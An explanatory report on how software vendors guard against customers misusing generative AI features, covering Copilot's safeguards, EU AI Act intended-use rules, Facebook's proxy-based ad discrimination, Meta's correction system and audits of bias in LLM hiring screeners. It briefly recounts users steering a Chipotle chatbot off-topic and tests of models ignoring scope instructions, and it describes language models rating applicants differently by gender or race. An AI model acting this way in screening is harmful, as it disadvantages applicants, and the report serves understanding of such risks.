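# How software vendors prevent customers from misusing generative AI features

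## Who makes an AI feature, who uses it and where a vendor can intervene

Vendors of software for office work, sales, marketing and recruitment now build features into their products that use generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or other content on request. Each feature usually has a stated task, such as drafting a sales email or summarising a meeting. The organisations that buy these products can use the features for purposes the vendor never intended, some of them discriminatory. A use is discriminatory if it treats people worse because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic, or if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without justification. Vendors try to prevent such uses through the design of the feature, contract terms and internal risk reviews. How far they can succeed depends partly on their position between the people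 who train the underlying model and the people its output concerns.

Some AI features turn a meeting transcript into a page of decisions and tasks. The model developer is the company that trained the AI model behind such a feature. The vendor builds the feature around that model, and often buys the model from another company. Microsoft's application card for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, names models from two outside developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The customer is the organisation that buys the product, such as an insurance company, and decides which staff get the feature and how to configure it. The end user is the employee who operates it, perhaps a manager who missed the meeting. The affected people might be colleagues who spoke in the meeting, or a job applicant who was discussed in it and may never learn that a summary exists.

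European law has its own names for some of these positions. The customer that uses an AI system is a "deployer". A company that builds a model into an AI system is a "downstream provider", and according to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, it counts as one whether it made the model itself or obtained it from someone else under contract. A vendor therefore can't leave the role by pointing out that another firm trained the model. (What the vendor owes in law when a customer misuses the feature is a separate matter, which belongs with contracts and usage policies.)

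The vendor can change an AI feature for thousands of customers at once, but it rarely knows why a particular manager wants a particular summary. The manager knows, and the manager's employer may too. Misuse is hard to prevent mainly because the vendor controls the feature but usually lacks this knowledge.

### One request through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Suppose the manager opens Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat application, and types, "Summarise Tuesday's meeting and list what my team has to do." This text, the prompt, goes first to the orchestrator, software that passes material between the application, the company's data and the model. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, the orchestrator coordinates safety checks throughout the process and logs the exchange. That document covers Copilot Chat, a related product that can't fetch company files by itself, but the two products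 share an orchestrator.

The orchestrator combines the manager's words with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before sending them to the model. Connell points out in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* that the user never sees these instructions. Microsoft calls writing them metaprompting and gives the example of a line telling the model to answer in the user's preferred language. A vendor could also add a line telling the model never to rate the people in a meeting. This is probably the easiest place to intervene, since a new rule takes only one sentence, but the model may not follow it.

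The feature also needs data. The models in Copilot are large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the words in a sequence. That text doesn't include Tuesday's meeting, so Copilot retrieves the transcript, and possibly related emails or files, and adds them to the prompt. Supplying a model with source material this way is called grounding. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists the sources: work data such as emails, files, chats and meetings; the public web; and whatever the user attaches.

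Copilot retrieves only data that the user already has permission to open, so it won't use the board's files to answer a manager who can't access them. This is a firm limit on who can read something, but it doesn't restrict why they read it. A manager who always had access to two years of a team's chat messages, but never had time to read them, can now get a summary with a one-line request. The vendor can also choose which data to connect to a feature. A meeting summary feature that receives only the transcript can't include someone's sick leave unless somebody mentioned it in the meeting.

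The orchestrator sends the enlarged prompt to the model, which returns a draft for Copilot to check. For some of the checks, Copilot uses content classifiers, programs that flag text in unwanted categories such as hateful, violent or sexual content. Microsoft applies them to prompts as well as answers. If a classifier flags something, Copilot may withhold the answer or steer the user to another subject. Microsoft concedes that such services are "fallible and probabilistic" and that blocking all inappropriate content is hard.

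Even a more accurate classifier would have trouble detecting misuse of business features, because it analyzes only text. If a manager asks which meeting participants seemed least committed, the request is polite and the answer very likely is too. Whether the answer does harm depends on how the manager uses it, for instance to choose whom to dismiss, and the classifier has no information about that. A vendor could build a classifier for requests to rate people, but it would then have to decide how to handle a manager who asks who hasn't spoken yet in order to invite them to speak.

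The reply now appears in Teams. When an answer draws on business documents, Copilot cites them where it can so that the user can check it, and Microsoft places notices in the product that AI content may contain errors. A vendor can also design the interface to restrict what users can enter, which is a much stronger measure than a notice. Copilot has an open text box. A feature with only a "Summarise" button would prevent users from asking about commitment, but also from asking the many useful questions that customers pay for.

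Before the answer reaches the user, the system stores a copy of it and the prompt in the customer's own part of Microsoft 365, for audits and legal searches. The customer is therefore best placed to see what people ask for.

The vendor can also intervene at two points outside the path of any single request. One is the administrator's settings, which give the customer some control. For example, Copilot has a component that can operate a web browser on the user's behalf, and the customer's administrator can switch it off or restrict the sites it may visit. The other is the contract, including the code of conduct that Microsoft attaches to its AI services for organisations. In the application card, Microsoft also asks customers to avoid uses with a consequential effect on someone's access to employment, credit, housing or insurance. Unlike the technical checks, these documents can cover what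 the manager does with the summary after closing the window, but they depend on the customer reading and following them.

### A general model beneath a narrow feature

Customers misused software long before generative AI. Anyone could keep a blacklist in a spreadsheet, for example. But a program with one purpose could do only what its programmers had written it to do. If a customer wanted a transcription program to score speakers for enthusiasm, the vendor would normally have had to build that feature, and so would have known about it.

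A feature built on a large language model starts instead with a general ability, which the vendor has to narrow to the task it is selling. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, a general-purpose model is one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products by other companies. No part of such a model is reserved for meetings. It produces a summary because the instructions and the prompt ask for one, and different wording will produce a poem or a ranking of employees. Any use the vendor fails to exclude remains available to the customer.

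In one ordinary example from March 2026, users got the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer service chatbot to answer programming questions (CX Foundation, *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails*, 2026). Chipotle soon stopped this, and little harm resulted beyond some jokes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives an illustrative case with higher stakes, in which a user asks for a treatment recommendation from a feature meant to answer questions about configuring a clinical research platform. Even a medically correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms, because nobody designed or approved the feature for giving medical advice.

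*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well hidden instructions alone keep a general model to one task. It gave models system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and should not answer, and a stock reply for anything out of scope. The models then received factual exam questions unrelated to the assistant's job. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99.9% of them, GPT-5 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, declined 7.9%. Small size can't be the whole explanation, since two other small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, declined more than 97%.

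All of these models now have successors, so the exact rates matter less than how widely they vary. The same instructions can work nearly perfectly on one model and almost not at all on another. Vendors switch models, and Microsoft chooses one for each feature based on needs such as speed. A vendor that changes a feature's model would be wise to test the feature's limits again.

I would also expect these figures to flatter the models where misuse of a business feature is concerned.

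Instructions to stay on topic can keep a meeting-summary feature from answering algebra questions but may do nothing to stop it from appraising staff. A question about who seemed least committed in a meeting is on topic, unlike an exam question put to a bank's assistant.

CX Foundation quotes Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, on the Chipotle case. He advises companies to enforce a chatbot's scope "at the product level, not just in the prompt". Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, does something similar. Its *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) lists, among the safeguards for its AI agents, classifiers that sort requests into on-topic and off-topic, separately from the model that writes the answer.

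### How vendors came to ask what customers do

Salesforce is also the vendor with the best-documented account of how it came to face this question. The account begins before generative AI, with a customer that used an ordinary product much as Salesforce had sold it. In March 2018 the company signed a contract to provide recruitment software to US Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency. That summer, while the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border, more than 650 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to re-examine the contract. According to BuzzFeed News' *Employees Of Another Major Tech Company Are Petitioning Government Contracts*, they also wanted the company to draw up a plan for checking how customers used all of its products and how much harm resulted.

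Benioff kept the contract. He called the separations immoral but argued that Salesforce's software played no part in them, according to *Marc Benioff Is 'Proud' of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018), a Bloomberg report in Fortune. A vendor can make such a claim with confidence only if it knows how the customer uses the product. The employees' request for a plan addressed this need to know.

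Later in 2018 Benioff announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use, and in December Salesforce (2018) named Paula Goldman as its first head. It is a little uncertain how directly the border contract led to the office. Principia Advisory, a consultancy that worked for Salesforce on its ethical principles, connects the two outright in *Pioneering technology, responsibly*. Rob Katz, a Salesforce vice president, is less specific. In *Can vs. Should*, an interview for LRN's compliance podcast, he recalls that many of the questions behind the office came from employees, at a time when technology workers generally were asking what their products were used for. Salesforce (2020) does not mention the contract and refers instead to an "inflection point" for the industry.

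The office's early rules dealt with what customers did. One forbade them to let a Salesforce chatbot pass for a human. Another barred them from using the company's e-commerce software to sell assault weapons to private individuals. Katz notes that selling firearms online is technically legal in the United States, so the rule was stricter than the law. Salesforce set up a dedicated policy team in 2019.

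Employees are still raising the original question. In February 2026, after news that Salesforce had been pitching its technology to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, more than 1,400 of them were circulating a letter urging Benioff to cancel any potential business with the agency, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026).

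## Intended use, foreseeable misuse and unforeseen use

The Salesforce employees who signed those letters wanted to know what customers did with the company's products. That knowledge shows which customers are misusing a product only if someone has already stated what the product is for.

The EU AI Act gives legal weight to a vendor's statement of intended use. The Act bans some practices and sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. For office software, this classification depends on whether the system's purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, managing workers and credit scoring. The rules for these purposes take effect on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

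### The two definitions in the AI Act

The Act calls intended use the "intended purpose". Point 12 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including its "specific context and conditions of use". The provider must have specified it in the instructions, in sales material and statements, or in the technical documentation.

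The provider here is the vendor, which puts the system on the market under its own name. The intended use is what the vendor tells people the system is for, in the manual, the brochure and probably the salesperson's pitch. Neither the vendor's private hopes nor the customer's plans count. If an insurer buys a meeting summariser to watch its claims staff, that doesn't make surveillance an intended use.

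Under the Act, a purpose includes the context and conditions of use as well as the task. "Summarising meetings for the people invited to them" is therefore closer to what the Act requires than "summarising meetings", which is only a task. A customer could depart from the fuller purpose just by sending the summaries to someone else.

The definition doesn't mention what the system can do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software for comparing contract bids, which doesn't become a recruitment system merely because it could, in theory, assess a bid from a self-employed person. This matters a great deal for features built on general models, which can perform many different tasks.

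Point 13 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition does not require harm, bad intent or rule-breaking, so a harmless or even helpful use can be misuse under the Act. Because the definition includes interaction with other systems, it also covers cases in which no individual decides to misuse anything. For example, a customer's personnel software might automatically import meeting summaries and store them in employees' files.

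The European Commission's *Recital 65* explains that foreseeable uses are those one can expect from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the system's characteristics. For example, if a system has an open text box beside the transcript of a team meeting, it is easy to predict that users will ask about the team members.

Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so it never includes harm from a use the vendor recommended. Misuse is foreseeable if the vendor could have expected it, even if it didn't. For example, a vendor that never thought of managers ranking their staff has overlooked a foreseeable misuse. A use is unforeseeable only if a careful vendor would also have missed it, and the Act has no term for such uses. A use presumably stops being unforeseeable once the vendor receives reports of it. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*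 (2025) stresses the need to respond to "previously unforeseen risks" even after release.

### How Microsoft and Salesforce divide uses

The same report sets out three classes of use. The closest to the Act's foreseeable misuse is unsupported use, which covers foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. Under this definition, a use can be unsupported just because Microsoft did not test it, even if no document rules it out.

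Sensitive uses are those that could significantly affect society or people, for instance their life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Microsoft's product teams must report them to its Office of Responsible AI, which then requires extra steps. An intended use can also be sensitive, because sensitivity depends on how much is at stake. For example, if Microsoft sold a product for shortlisting job applicants, shortlisting would be both an intended and a sensitive use.

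Restricted uses are those on which that office has placed specific limits, usually on development or deployment. The company decides which uses to restrict, and the office updates the definitions periodically. The three classes can overlap. For example, using a general office assistant to rank applicants is plausibly both unsupported and sensitive, and Microsoft could also restrict it.

Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a team that tests the company's models and features for biased and toxic output. The team probes "edge cases", which Salesforce labels malicious use. It also looks for undesirable outputs when people use the product as expected, which Salesforce labels "benign misuse".

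The second label is confusing because nobody has misused anything in these cases. For example, a salesperson asks for an email to a new customer, as the vendor intended, and the model writes something condescending because the customer is 80. Under the Act, this would be a risk of the intended purpose. Salesforce had employees invent detailed personas and use the AI in simulated work situations to find subtle cases like this.

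Salesforce's two labels don't clearly cover a manager who uses meeting summaries in good faith to appraise staff. Such a manager isn't attacking the system, but isn't using it as expected either. The labels describe one team's testing, though, and are not a complete classification. Elsewhere in its report, Salesforce recommends assessing all the harmful effects a developer could reasonably foresee.

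### Malice, honest departures and harm from ordinary use

None of these schemes separates all the situations a vendor has to deal with. Consider a feature sold for drafting emails to job applicants.

One recruiter uses the feature to write insulting messages to an applicant who complained. This is a malicious use. The recruiter knows that it is wrong and will probably rephrase the request if the feature refuses, so a warning is unlikely to help much.

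Another recruiter pastes in six applications and asks which applicants deserve an interview. This is an honest use outside the stated purpose. The recruiter may not know that the vendor tested the feature only for writing emails, and might stop if told.

If a colleague follows the vendor's instructions exactly and the feature's drafts are still friendlier to applicants with some names than with others, the harm results from the intended use. Rules about customers' conduct can't fix this because the customer has done nothing wrong, so the vendor has to correct or withdraw the feature.

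Finally, a recruiter with dyslexia uses the feature to rewrite dense internal memos in plain language, a beneficial use that nobody planned. If the vendor could have predicted it, the Act's wording puts it in the same category as the request to pick interviewees. A guardrail that confined the feature to applicant emails would block both uses. A sensible vendor would treat them very differently, perhaps by testing the plain-language use and adding it to the stated purpose.

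As with meeting summaries, the vendor often can't tell from the request alone which of these situations it faces. The recruiter with six applications may want to save an hour, or may want an excuse to reject the older candidates.

### Three hard cases

In an interview with LRN, Rob Katz of Salesforce said he would allow a doctor to use AI to summarise notes, provided the tool met American health privacy rules, but not to make medical decisions. Likewise, a lawyer could use it to summarise client notes but not to advise the client. Katz conceded that in this work "it's not clear where that line is".

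One workable test is whether the output contains a medical conclusion that the notes don't. Repeating a doctor's note of "probable appendicitis" is summarising, but adding that phrase when the notes record only pain and fever is suggesting a diagnosis. The test doesn't cover omissions, though. A summary that drops a drug allergy contains no new conclusion and stays within the stated purpose, yet it could be more dangerous than a suggested diagnosis that the doctor would have checked.

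Suppose someone asks which colleague contributed most to a meeting. A transcript can show who spoke longest, but who contributed most is a judgement, and the model will make it. The European Commission's draft treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour "systematically". Behaviour can include how workers interact with colleagues, and the evaluation needn't affect anyone's pay.

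A manager who asks every Friday and saves the answers for the annual review is evaluating staff systematically, while a project leader who asks once, in order to thank someone, hardly is. Each request looks the same, so the difference appears only in the pattern of requests and in what the manager does with the answers. The draft offers vendors one way to avoid this problem, since it doesn't count a system as high-risk if the system compares a worker's sales results with the company average and shows the comparison only to that worker. A meeting feature could similarly show each participant only their own share of the speaking time.

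The draft is firmer about using a writing assistant to rank job applicants. Evaluating candidates includes scoring, ranking and judging them in words, and the output must appreciably influence the hiring decision but need not settle it. A recruiter's promise to review the ranking therefore doesn't change the purpose. The Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems and rejects the idea that adding it makes a system low-risk.

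Other AI help with writing in the same personnel department can be exempt from the high-risk class. The draft describes a consultancy whose managers decide on promotions, assign ratings and write their justifications before an AI assistant improves the language. The assistant is exempt because it doesn't alter the outcome. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has already chosen is also exempt, but a tool that works out the necessary qualifications itself is not.

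The test in these examples is whether a person made the judgement before the software wrote the text. This is easy to apply to a feature with a fixed sequence of steps. It is harder with an open text box, where a user can go from polishing a finished assessment to requesting a new one in a single sentence.

### What the Copilot card leaves undecided

The application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how a vendor can declare intended use for a product with so many possible uses. Microsoft gives chat, search, summarisation, writing assistance, and captioning or transcription as examples, for use "across a variety of industries", so the list isn't exhaustive. It adds that it did not design Copilot for every possible scenario.

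The card then advises against uses that could cause significant physical or psychological injury, such as diagnosing patients or prescribing medication, and uses that affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, including access to jobs and credit. For high-stakes fields such as medicine and finance, Microsoft asks customers only to "carefully consider" their use.

The card describes intended uses as operations, such as summarising, and uses to avoid mostly by their consequences, so the same use can fall under both. For example, a recruiter might have Copilot summarise five job interviews, which is an intended use, and then pick a candidate from the summaries, which is a use to avoid. The warning should probably prevail because it is more specific, but the card doesn't settle this.

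After telling customers to avoid consequential uses, Microsoft further down tells them to "exercise caution and evaluate outcomes" when they use Copilot for consequential decisions, and it names employment among them. It says customers should make sure that the people concerned can understand the decision, appeal it and update the data behind it. This is good advice for a company that is going to use Copilot in hiring, but it is odd to give it about a use that customers are supposed to avoid. A charitable reading is that Microsoft expects some customers to ignore the first instruction and wants to limit the damage, but a customer could just as easily conclude that hiring is allowed with care.

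The card's breadth also makes it hard to establish whether Copilot works. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Microsoft notes that users may disagree about whether an output is useful, and defines Copilot's performance broadly as working "as users expect". That is understandable for a product with so many uses, but it lets users set the standard, so a recruiter who expects a ranking and gets one might call that good performance.

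### Whether a vendor can narrow its way out

If the vendor decides what the intended purpose is, it could apparently escape responsibility just by stating that the product is not for hiring, while still selling it to customers who use it to rank job applicants.

Some lawyers take the responsibility away from the vendor even without that sentence. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user of tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT determines the specific use and so defines the intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, which refers only to the provider. The firm itself warns that the Commission's draft may complicate matters for vendors.

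Under the draft, whether a one-sentence exclusion works depends on the vendor's other documents. If they present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the material. DLA Piper thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many vendors of general AI explicitly advertise their products for human resources and recruitment. The two passages on consequential decisions in the Copilot card might also fall short of it.

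This argument works well against a vendor whose advertising contradicts its contract, but less well against one whose documents are consistent. Under the draft, a system can be high-risk under that list only if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. A vendor that removes hiring from its terms, brochures, demonstrations and manuals has a strong case that hiring isn't an intended purpose, even if it suspects that some customers will use the system for hiring anyway.

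The concept of foreseeable misuse does little to close this gap, even though ranking applicants with a writing assistant is easy to foresee. Recital 65 concerns what providers of high-risk systems must identify and warn about, so a vendor that keeps its product out of the high-risk class also avoids that duty. The concept therefore matters mainly for products that the high-risk rules already cover, and has little effect on a general office assistant whose vendor has excluded every high-risk use.

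Responsibility may then move to the customer. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* imagines that Microsoft forbids the use of Copilot for filtering job applications and that someone at a customer screens CVs with it anyway. The customer would have changed the system's purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing, a prospect that one lawyer quoted there calls a "massive time bomb". (What vendor and customer owe in such a case belongs with usage policies.)

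All this rests on a draft that would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consistent exclusions have some value regardless, since they cost the vendor sales to customers who want a hiring tool and give honest customers clear notice. But they don't change the software, so a writing assistant that can rank applicants will still do so for anyone who asks unless the vendor builds in a safeguard.

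## Discriminatory use and the problem of proxies

A vendor worried that customers will discriminate when ranking job applicants might start by keeping race, sex and age out of the data its feature receives. This stops the crudest requests but does much less about others, because a postcode, a first name or a list of hobbies can reveal much of the same information. Researchers call these details proxies.

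### Treatment and effect

Anti-discrimination law in the United States and Europe covers two kinds of discrimination. Discrimination by treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a recruiter tells a writing assistant to leave out everyone over 50. Discrimination by effect, which US lawyers call disparate impact, means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. An instruction to leave out everyone with a career gap of more than a year doesn't mention sex, but it will probably exclude more women than men, since women more often stop work to look after children.

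A rule that affects one group more than another isn't always unlawful. A haulage company can reject applicants who have no lorry licence, even if nearly all licence holders are men, because the job requires one. It would find it harder to justify a rule about career gaps.

A customer can therefore discriminate through an AI feature without meaning to. It may ask for something whose effect it hasn't thought about, as with the career gap. Or it may ask for something harmless, such as a short assessment of each application, and the model may describe similar people differently. The customer is unlikely to notice this, since no single assessment looks wrong and the pattern appears only across many of them. (Who answers for such a pattern is at issue in Mobley v. Workday, a rejected applicant's lawsuit against a recruitment software vendor.)

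### How a postcode can stand in for a group

Suppose a company uses a marketing feature to decide whom to invite to a training course. Its list covers two districts of 1,000 people each. In the first district, 800 people belong to group A and 200 to group B, and in the second the numbers are reversed. The company picks the first district, perhaps because earlier courses sold well there. It therefore invites 80% of the people in group A and 20% of those in group B, although nobody used a field for group membership and the list may not have one.

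The lower rate divided by the higher is 0.25, which is far below the four-fifths, or 0.8, used as a rule of thumb in US employment practice. Under that rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination by effect. The rule gives a sense of scale here, though it concerns decisions such as hiring, not invitations to courses, and an employer that fails it can still try to justify its decisions.

Much less segregated districts would also fail the rule. If the districts stay mirror images of each other, the ratio drops below 0.8 once group A makes up more than five-ninths (about 56%) of the first district. Weak proxies can also fail the rule in combination. Suppose a customer applies three filters, and group B passes each at 90% of group A's rate. Each filter satisfies the rule on its own, but if they are independent, the combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

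Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, proposed a measure of this kind for advertising. Counting only people who might want what the ad offers, they divide the share of a group that an advertiser targets by the share of everyone else that it targets. They suggest treating a ratio above 1.25 or below 0.8 as discriminatory. They prefer this to judging advertisers by their intent, because intent is hard to observe and such a test would excuse those who discriminate through carelessness.

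### Facebook takes away the fields

Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, has made the best-documented attempt to stop customers from discriminating through software. Its customers here are advertisers, who select people from a large database, much as companies do with marketing software.

In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. The ad targeted people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it 15 minutes later. ProPublica later clarified that the ad did not itself offer housing. Facebook answered that its policies forbade discrimination and that affinity, in effect a proxy for race, was not race itself, because the company inferred it from the pages and posts people had liked.

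The next month, Facebook said it would disable the affinity option for housing, employment and credit ads (Fortune, 2016). In 2017, ProPublica found that the system still failed to stop discriminatory housing ads, according to the advocacy group CDT (2018). That November, Facebook switched off the option to exclude these groups from any ad until it could better prevent misuse. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, announced the change in a letter quoted by Fortune (2017).

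Speicher and colleagues tested whether removing this one field would hinder a determined advertiser. They took voter records from North Carolina, which list race, and uploaded groups of voters of a single race to Facebook. They then used the advertising interface to find how many people in each group had a given attribute. Black voters were about 7.1 times as likely as others to have the African-American affinity label. They were also 6.4 times as likely to have the label "very liberal", and 4.9 times as likely to have one for an interest in online games. An advertiser who chose only "very conservative" users would have reached Black voters at 0.18 times the rate of everyone else, a worse ratio than in the two-district example.

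An advertiser could also upload a list of names and phone numbers instead of selecting attributes. Facebook would then receive no sensitive field, because the advertiser would have already sorted the people on the list. Speicher and colleagues only measured audience sizes and ran no ads, so their results show what advertisers could do but not how many did it.

In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others. It agreed to remove targeting by age, gender and some kinds of location from housing, employment and credit ads. It also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list. The new version for these ads, Special Ad Audiences, ignored profile fields such as age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and ZIP code, but still looked for people with similar online behaviour.

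Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions. They uploaded lists of 10,000 voters with a known mix of men and women, had each tool build an audience from each list, and ran the same ad to both audiences. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the ad's delivery went to women with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one, which had no access to gender. The evidence on race pointed the same way, but they call it suggestive because they could check only users who appeared in the voter records.

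They then posed as an employer looking for more people like its current staff. They built two Special Ad audiences, one from about 11,000 Facebook employees and one from about 11,000 random Americans, and ran the same job ad to both. Men made up 88% of the recipients in the employee-based audience and 54% in the random one. Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that Facebook had probably built the tool just as the settlement required. The remaining data about people's behaviour still contained enough information to reproduce the pattern. A vendor should expect similar results when a customer asks a generative sales or recruitment feature for "more people like our best ones".

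In August 2019, US housing officials proposed a rule that would have given a company a defence against claims of discriminatory effect if it could show that its model's inputs were not substitutes or close proxies for protected characteristics. Special Ad Audiences shows why that defence is weak. A company could check hundreds of inputs one at a time, find none objectionable, and still have a model that sorts people by sex.

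### Skew that no advertiser asked for

Even when an ad's target audience is perfectly neutral, the platform still chooses which members of that audience see the ad. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure the effect of this choice separately from targeting. They gave job ads identical targeting and changed only the content. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi company jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black.

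Facebook's automatic estimate of who would find an ad relevant was at least part of the cause. To show this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. The ads still reached different audiences. Budget also affected delivery, because some users cost more to reach. The same ad's audience was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one.

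A generative feature that writes advertisements can affect who sees them, even if it has nothing to do with targeting and its vendor thinks of it as a simple writing aid. If it tends to illustrate a cashier's job with a picture of a woman, the platform may well show the ad mostly to women. The wording can also discourage people who do see the ad. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of models applied to recruitment, cites earlier evidence that gendered wording in job advertisements sustains inequality. A model trained on such advertisements could easily reproduce that wording.

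### Correcting the result instead of the inputs

In June 2022 Meta settled a US government case over ad targeting and delivery. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

For each housing ad, the VRS compares the people who have seen the ad with the people who were eligible to see it. The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's expected and actual shares of the showings. If men and women should each receive 50% but men receive 40% and women 60%, each difference is 10 percentage points and the variance is 10%. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users, which changes how often the ad wins the automatic auction for a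 place on their screens.

Meta met its targets in the latest results listed on the Justice Department's page. Guidehouse, the consultancy that acts as independent reviewer, reported them in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024. Among housing ads shown more than 1,000 times, 95.1% had a variance of at most 10% by sex, against a target of 91.7%, and 85.5% met the same limit by race, against a target of 81.0%. About one in seven of these ads therefore still exceeded the limit for race, as the settlement allows. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. When the Justice Department agreed the targets with Meta, it announced that court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026.

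In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair had the same content and budget, but the researchers switched the VRS on for one by declaring it a housing ad. None was really a housing ad, because leaving a real one undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. They used half the pairs to measure variance by race. Without the VRS, all 18 of these ads had a variance above 10%. With it, all 18 fell below 10%, and 15 fell below 5%.

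The test probably overstates how well the VRS works. Outsiders can't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so the researchers instead used the average delivery of the ads that had the VRS on, and ads tend to lie close to their own average. Still, ads for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women ended up with similar audiences, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

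With the VRS on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost the advertiser 12% more. For the hair product, both groups in four of six pairs saw less of the ad than they would have without it. Narrowing a gap by giving everyone less is called levelling down, and the settlement does not forbid it.

The settlement also measures showings rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has a variance of zero. It also gives every campaign equal weight, regardless of size. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of about 33,000 political ads that if a platform exempted the largest 19%, as the looser target for race permits, 79% of all showings would go uncorrected. They don't allege that Meta did this. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only race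 and gender, so it doesn't help disabled people, for example.

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job ads in 2023. In the test most relevant to hiring, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again and declared it a job or credit ad. Black users made up 55% to 60% of its audience, much closer to the 60% to 65% without the VRS than to the 43% to 44% under the housing label. One ad tried on three audiences is thin evidence, but it suggests that Meta applied the VRS less strongly where no court had set a target.

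### What a language model can read in an application

The vendor of a language model that screens applicants can't simply delete a field for sex or race, because the model receives a CV, which contains many proxies for both.

Names are the most obvious proxies for gender and race. Speicher and colleagues cite a technique that inferred people's gender from their names with 96.3% accuracy, and a company whose guesses at voters' race, based on name and address, matched the voters' own answers 91% of the time. A language model can treat people differently by name without making such a guess as a separate step, because some names appear more often near "nurse" in its training data and others near "engineer". These associations can influence which words it predicts next, so it may describe one applicant as "supportive" and another as "decisive" even if the word "woman" never appears.

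Removing the name from a CV helps less than one might hope, because the CV may still mention a women's football club, a degree from a historically Black university or a first language. Clues to identity can also come from the applicant's writing style, such as turns of phrase common among people who learned English late, and from what other people write about the applicant. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of identity cues on matched CVs, cites research on gender differences in how academic letters of recommendation use "agentic" words, about achieving and leading, and "communal" words, about helping and caring. If a model that scores such letters gives higher scores for words that referees use more often for men, women get lower scores even if the model never infers anyone's sex.

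The broadest recent audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), found that the size and direction of hiring bias depend on the model. It tested fourteen models as screeners, giving each more than 24,000 job postings with paired applications, a method that economists developed for testing human employers. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while every model from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap. The earlier preference for white applicants had also disappeared, and the newer models showed either no significant racial gap or a preference for Black applicants of between 0.37 and 3.01 points.

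These gaps are small next to those on Facebook, but a screener with a small gap in percentage points can still fail the four-fifths rule, which compares the groups' selection rates as a ratio. If a model advances 53% of one group and 50% of the other, the ratio is 0.94, which passes. If it advances 8% and 5%, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is 0.63, which fails. The second case is more realistic for popular employers, because they reject most applicants early.

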